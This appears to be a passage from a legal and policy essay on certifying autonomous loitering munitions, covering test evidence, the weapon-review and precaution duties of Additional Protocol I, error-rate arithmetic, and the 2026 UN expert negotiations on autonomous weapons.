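The delay is worthwhile if officials think the chance of a fault this serious is above about 13 per cent. If the munition would save 80 soldiers a month, the delay would lead to 400 more deaths, which is more than the tests could prevent even if the fault were certain to exist. So in a desperate enough war, officials can be right to field a weapon before they finish testing it.

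The calculation depends on figures that hurried officials are unlikely to have. They can't know that the munition would save ten soldiers a month unless someone has measured how well it works against this enemy, and less testing makes that estimate less reliable too. They also have to guess *q* before looking for the fault. People under pressure to field a weapon have a motive to overestimate the number of soldiers saved and underestimate *q*.

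It also treats all deaths alike, although different people bear the risks. Delaying the weapon endangers a force's own soldiers, whose commanders and families can complain to the government. A wrongful attack may kill foreign civilians, who have no say in the approval. Officials who respond only to pressure will therefore tend to field the weapon too early.

Armed forces can partly avoid this choice by fielding the munition with an operator first. The operator would approve each attack over the radio while the software recorded what it would have done alone. If it would have attacked a bus that the operator spared, engineers would learn of the error without anyone being killed. Soldiers would get a useful weapon sooner, and testers could study thousands of decisions from combat.

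The operator's choices would not always be correct, so investigators would have to check a sample of them. The records would also come from flights on which the radio link worked, so there would be the least evidence about flights on which it was jammed, which are the ones for which a force most wants an autonomous munition. An enemy who jams the link may be using other countermeasures in the same place, so the recorded flights may not be representative of the jammed ones.

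## Whether earlier assurance can meet the attacker's legal duties

An official's signature allows troops to use a weapon, but it does not make any particular attack lawful. Advocates of certification tend to merge two duties in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state to review a new weapon before adopting it. Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions in that attack. Test results can contribute a lot to meeting the first duty, but they contribute much less to meeting the second.

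### A lawful weapon and a lawful attack

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. For an autonomous weapon, they mainly need to know whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot either direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC considers reliable target selection critical here, so test reports provide the evidence reviewers need. If testers show that the loitering munition wrongly selects at most one vehicle in 1,000 over open desert by day, reviewers could reasonably conclude that forces can use it lawfully there. They might also forbid its use in towns, where nobody has tested it.

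Article 57 applies to each attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must not attack if that harm would be excessive, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

| | Article 36 | Article 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The state | Those who plan or decide on an attack |
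| When | Before the state adopts the weapon, and again after important changes | From planning until the attack takes place |
| What they must determine | Whether the law would prohibit using this weapon in some or all circumstances | Whether this object is a lawful target, and whether attacking it now would be lawful |
| What test results contribute | How the weapon performs in its expected conditions | How far to trust the weapon if today's conditions resemble the tests |
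| What test results leave open | Any use outside those conditions | Whose vehicle it is, who is near it and what has changed |

A weapon can pass its review and still be used in an unlawful attack. The ICRC gives the example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. That attack is indiscriminate even if the weapon is not. An attack is also indiscriminate if the commander does not know what else might trigger the weapon. A commander therefore needs to know what the testers found, including whether the weapon misidentifies tractors as tanks.

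War-crimes judges have rejected a defence similar to relying on an operating envelope. Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo, tried to justify attacks by arguing that they took place in zones that were military in character. As Sari recounts, the appeal judges held that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case. A careful commander using a tested munition would present very different facts, but by the same reasoning, if the munition hit a tractor, the commander could not defend the attack merely by showing that the tractor was in an approved area of desert.

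If, as Corn claims, an autonomous weapon's compliance depends almost exclusively on its development, most of the legal assessment would take place in the Article 36 review. But the official who certifies the munition months earlier is not planning an attack. The British military manual applies the duty to take precautions to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier. The commander who chooses where and when to use the munition clearly has that discretion. An engineer who sets its confidence threshold also influences every attack it carries out, but does so without knowing about any of them.

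### Treaty and custom

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and India have not. Customary law, which develops from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it, also binds states outside the treaty. Sari notes that customary law includes the duty to verify targets. The ICRC also lists as customary the other main precautions and the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

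The duty to review new weapons is less firmly established for states outside Additional Protocol I. The ICRC describes it as an obligation on the protocol's parties, but stresses that reviews help any state obey the law. The United States, which is not a party, conducts reviews under its own rules, including Army and Air Force regulations and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. If it abolished these reviews, it would not breach Article 36, but its commanders would still have to verify their targets.

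### What "everything feasible" requires

The duty to verify requires attackers to make a proper effort, but not to guarantee the right result. One draft of the protocol would have required them to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military objectives. At the negotiating conference, the British delegation objected that this absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the delegates settled on "everything feasible". Several states, including Britain and Germany, later defined feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations. According to Sari, commanders may consider the danger to troops who would gather more information and the other demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft.

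An attacker who does everything feasible and still hits an ambulance has not broken this rule, which helps the defender of certification. But a low error rate is not enough to satisfy the rule. Suppose two commanders launch identical munitions with the same certificate over similar squares. Both have the latest reconnaissance photographs, but only one studies them. Both munitions destroy a tank. The commander who ignored the photographs has still failed to do everything feasible.

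A precaution is something an attacker does, so a weapon's error rate is not itself a precaution, but choosing a munition that errs on 0.1 per cent of vehicles over one that errs on 1 per cent can be, since Article 57 covers the choice of weapon. Preparation, such as good sensors and thorough tests, can also count. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a commander must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets.

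But these preparations cannot replace a further check that is feasible on the day of the attack. The ICRC argues that technical features alone do not amount to all feasible precautions, and that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker for skipping a useful precaution. If the commander has a drone with a working camera link that could do the same job as the munition, the law may require using the drone instead.

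### Why the error rate does not give the certainty

A certified error rate does not show whether an attack meets the standards of certainty in national manuals, because the share of wrong attacks also depends on how common targets are. Take the munition that recognises 95 per cent of targets and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for them. If *s* is the share of vehicles that are targets, the chance that a vehicle it selects really is one is:

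0.95*s* / (0.95*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*))

The munition meets Norway's standard, more likely than not, only if at least about ten of every 1,000 vehicles are targets. If an official took France's "reasonable certainty" to mean 95 per cent, the munition would need far more targets:

| Certainty required | Targets needed per 1,000 vehicles if the error rate is 1 per cent | Targets needed per 1,000 vehicles if the error rate is 0.1 per cent |
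|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | About 10 | About 1 |
| 95 per cent | About 167 | About 20 |

Testers can measure a munition's error rate, but commanders need recent reconnaissance to know what share of the objects in the area are targets. In the earlier example, 18 of 20 tanks drive away after the scouts have counted them. The less accurate munition would meet Norway's standard before the tanks leave and fail it afterwards. The commander would then no longer have grounds for the attack, even though the certificate was still accurate.

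### Whether a machine may do the verifying

Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may carry out these duties. The law professor Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires someone or something to complete an analysis, but does not require human judgment in targeting. Jensen expects that autonomous weapons may one day do this analysis at least as well as people. Jensen also takes the wide disagreement among states on the question as evidence that no existing rule reserves targeting decisions for humans.

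The treaty's wording offers some support. The English text refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which seems to mean people, but it does not specify what tools they may use. Sari adds that the equally authentic French text uses a phrase that need not be limited to natural persons. Britain has suggested that the real concern may be whether machines can meet the existing standards, not whether the standards are adequate. Using a weapon that cannot meet them is already unlawful, so on this view no separate rule about humans is needed.

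Jensen's argument supports certification more than the others do, because good test results would be evidence that the machine can do the analysis. But the analysis includes much more than recognising a tank. The munition or a person must also judge whether harm to civilians would be excessive and whether new facts require the attack to stop. A certified error rate for vehicle recognition is not evidence of either ability. To meet Jensen's test over farmland, developers would need to show that the munition can make these judgments too, and nobody has yet turned them into requirements that testers can score. The case for using the munition is much stronger over empty desert, because there is less to judge.

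### Answering for the whole hour at launch

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessment, because armed forces are abstract entities that act only through people. A machine may still perform technical tasks. Nobody intervenes after activation, so a person has to make the assessment before launch.

Whether earlier assurance can meet the attacker's legal duties depends on when an attack is taken to begin. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that starts when somebody activates the weapon, even if it has not yet found a target. It compares activation to laying a mine, because a 1996 treaty on mines applies several rules about attacks from the moment a mine is placed. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins.

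The commander's assessment must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, which may include the arrival of the refugee convoy. If a road through the square leads from a town under shelling, the commander should expect people to flee along it. In the ICRC's view, launching the munition would then be unlawful, however well it had performed in tests. If the nearest town is 200 km away and no road crosses the square, the commander has a much stronger case that the launch is lawful. The commander can use the error rate to help predict what the munition might hit, but not who will enter the square.

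This is a sensible way to judge a launch, and it explains why the ICRC wants short searches in small areas without civilians. The ICRC's requirement that commanders ensure "any and all possible strikes" will comply is harder to defend. No tested weapon has an error rate of zero, so some possible strike will always be wrong. Taken literally, the requirement restores the absolute duty that the treaty's negotiators rejected. It makes more sense as a duty to foresee what a careful commander could foresee, and not to launch if serious doubt remains.

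### Four parts of verification

Sari's objection that there is no particular vehicle to verify at activation depends on dividing the duty into four parts. The first two are gathering information about a possible target and its surroundings, and assessing how reliable that information is. The third, legal characterisation, is deciding whether an object of this kind, in these circumstances, is a lawful target. The fourth, individuation, is confirming that the particular object about to be hit is the one to which the earlier work applies.

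In an ordinary planned attack, the duty continues until the weapon is fired, and whoever fires it completes the last part. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting an object on an approved target list does not discharge the duty, because the information must still be current when the attack takes place. A weapon's certificate is further removed from the attack than such a list, because it does not name a target.

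An autonomous weapon takes over some of the four parts. The Harpy takes over little, because its operators have already decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, and the signal it matches is the feature that defines them. Sari contrasts this with a system modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise types of target from learned images. Like the loitering munition, such a system relies on proxies for the legally relevant features, so it reaches its conclusion less directly.

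| Part of verification | Before launch | During the search | What a certified error rate adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff study photographs and reports of the square | The camera records vehicles | How well the sensor performed in tests |
| Assessing reliability | Staff check how old and how consistent the reports are | The software applies its confidence threshold | Whether that threshold worked in tested conditions |
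| Legal characterisation | Lawyers confirm that working enemy tanks are lawful targets | The software cannot tell whether a tank's crew means to surrender | Nothing, beyond showing how often the software finds tanks |
| Individuation | Nobody can do this, because no vehicle has been selected | The software matches one vehicle to the target profile | How often such matches were right in tests |

Test evidence matters most to Sari's argument in the last row. Once the munition is out of contact, only its software can apply the general decision about tanks to the vehicle in front of it. A low error rate is evidence that the software can do so reliably. Sari accepts that forces may in some circumstances delegate all four parts to a machine, provided it can verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

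Sari also limits this argument by saying that, other things being equal, the duty to do everything feasible requires people to take part if they could feasibly verify the target with greater confidence than the machine. So a commander with a working video link should normally look at a doubtful vehicle. The law does not require waiting for that look if the delay would let an incoming missile hit a ship. The munition that spends an hour over the square is usually closer to the first case, as long as the link works.

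The case is harder when the link fails, because looking is then no longer feasible. At 10.22 the commander hears about the convoy and has every reason to suspend the attack, but cannot. Nobody can expect the commander to do the impossible at that point, but it would be odd if a commander could escape the duty to cancel by choosing a weapon that made cancelling impossible. It is better to judge the commander on the decision made at 10.00, when another weapon, a shorter search or a delay may have been feasible. Nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight either, but the gunners choose where it will land, and it usually arrives within a minute or two. The munition searches for an hour and has not selected a target when it is launched.

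The same gap affects proportionality, which nobody can assess before the munition has a target. Without a communications link, the munition cannot refer that judgment to a person, and current systems cannot make it themselves. The only option left of those Sari considers is to break off the attack at any sign of civilians. Certification would therefore have to cover how reliably the munition detects civilians and their property, in addition to tanks.

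### A decision owed to the person attacked

Sari argues that the ICRC's position logically implies that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. If a machine may never make any part of the legal assessment, and nobody can classify a particular vehicle at launch, no one can lawfully fulfil the duty. Neither the ICRC nor most states accept that conclusion, but the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti do. In a 2016 book chapter that Sari cites, they argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law requires attackers to exercise discretion and these weapons cannot.

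Lieblich and Benvenisti draw on administrative law, the rules on how officials use their powers. An official deciding whether to grant a permit normally cannot apply a fixed rule and refuse to consider anything unusual about the applicant, who is owed a decision about their own case. By analogy, a person who may be killed is owed a decision by someone able to consider the facts at the time. An autonomous weapon only carries out a decision that its makers and users fixed before they knew anything about that person.

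On this argument, even an extremely low certified error rate cannot substitute for discretion. Suppose the munition mistakes a tractor for a tank and attacks it. It would have spared 999 similar tractors, but that does not help the driver. Nobody considered whether something about this tractor, such as the children in its trailer, should have stopped the attack. Better testing could make such deaths rarer, but still nobody would be judging whether each attack should go ahead.

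The argument covers something that averages leave out, but it is hard to apply to war as a whole. Soldiers who shell a trench do not consider each person inside it, and the law does not give enemy soldiers anything like a hearing. A hurried gunner may consider none of the many unusual cases that careful planners can consider in advance. The argument has little force when the target is an incoming missile, which has nobody aboard, although the interceptor may endanger people nearby. It is strongest against weapons that target people, or vehicles that may carry civilians, when somebody could have looked at the target first.

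One possible reply relies on the protocol's rule that attackers must presume a person is a civilian if they are in doubt. Sari argues that a machine can apply this presumption by holding fire whenever its confidence is too low. That may produce the outcome the rule requires. Lieblich and Benvenisti could answer that choosing the threshold is a decision made in advance, and that the threshold cannot respond to a reason for doubt that its designers left out. More test data would not settle this disagreement, which is partly about whether the law protects people only from wrongful attacks or also from attacks that nobody has properly considered.

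### What the UN experts wrote

The government experts meeting under the UN convention on conventional weapons worked from a rolling text, a draft their chair revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) recorded provisional agreement on some wording, with nothing final until the whole text was agreed. The version of 5 June 2026, which Sari analyses, requires states to use these weapons only in accordance with the law of armed conflict. It also provides that human judgment and control are necessary to uphold compliance, but that constant direct control is not.

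The text leaves the central dispute open. One clause calls for a responsible chain of command that includes "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean a person must make every legal assessment, as the ICRC wants, or only that a person must answer for how the assessment is made. Several delegations complained that the idea of context-appropriate human judgment and control was vague and did not clearly reflect existing law. Under another clause, people remain responsible for their decisions because they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

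By July the experts' draft report included more on testing. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required testing and evaluation, including in "realistic and variable operational environments". Weapons had to be adequately predictable and reliable in identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The draft also prohibited using a weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It separately required human judgment and control, with specific measures for putting this into practice.

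The draft therefore treated testing and human judgment as separate requirements, much as the American directive does. A state could not satisfy the human judgment requirement with a good test report alone. The ICRC argued that the testing requirements help make human control meaningful, since commanders cannot control a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict.

The ICRC wanted stricter limits on what these weapons may attack. Earlier versions of the draft had restricted them to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, but the July version dropped this limit. The change would matter a great deal for a munition that targets civilian lorries in military use, though little for one that targets tanks. The July draft also lacked the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants.

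### The November conference

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so the convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with their work. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for new law, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. But the convention works by consensus, so even a large majority is not enough.

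The conference failed to start treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and in the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain unsettled. JURIST also attributes the lack of a negotiating mandate to American and Russian opposition. Both countries have argued that existing law is sufficient.

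Drafting will continue until 2028, and the experts are to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). For now, governments have to apply existing law to these weapons, and they interpret that law differently. A Norwegian commander who launched the munition would have to follow Article 57 as treaty law, while an American commander would have to follow customary law and the Pentagon's own rules. Both would have to do everything feasible to verify the target, but states have not agreed whether the munition's software may complete the verification after launch.
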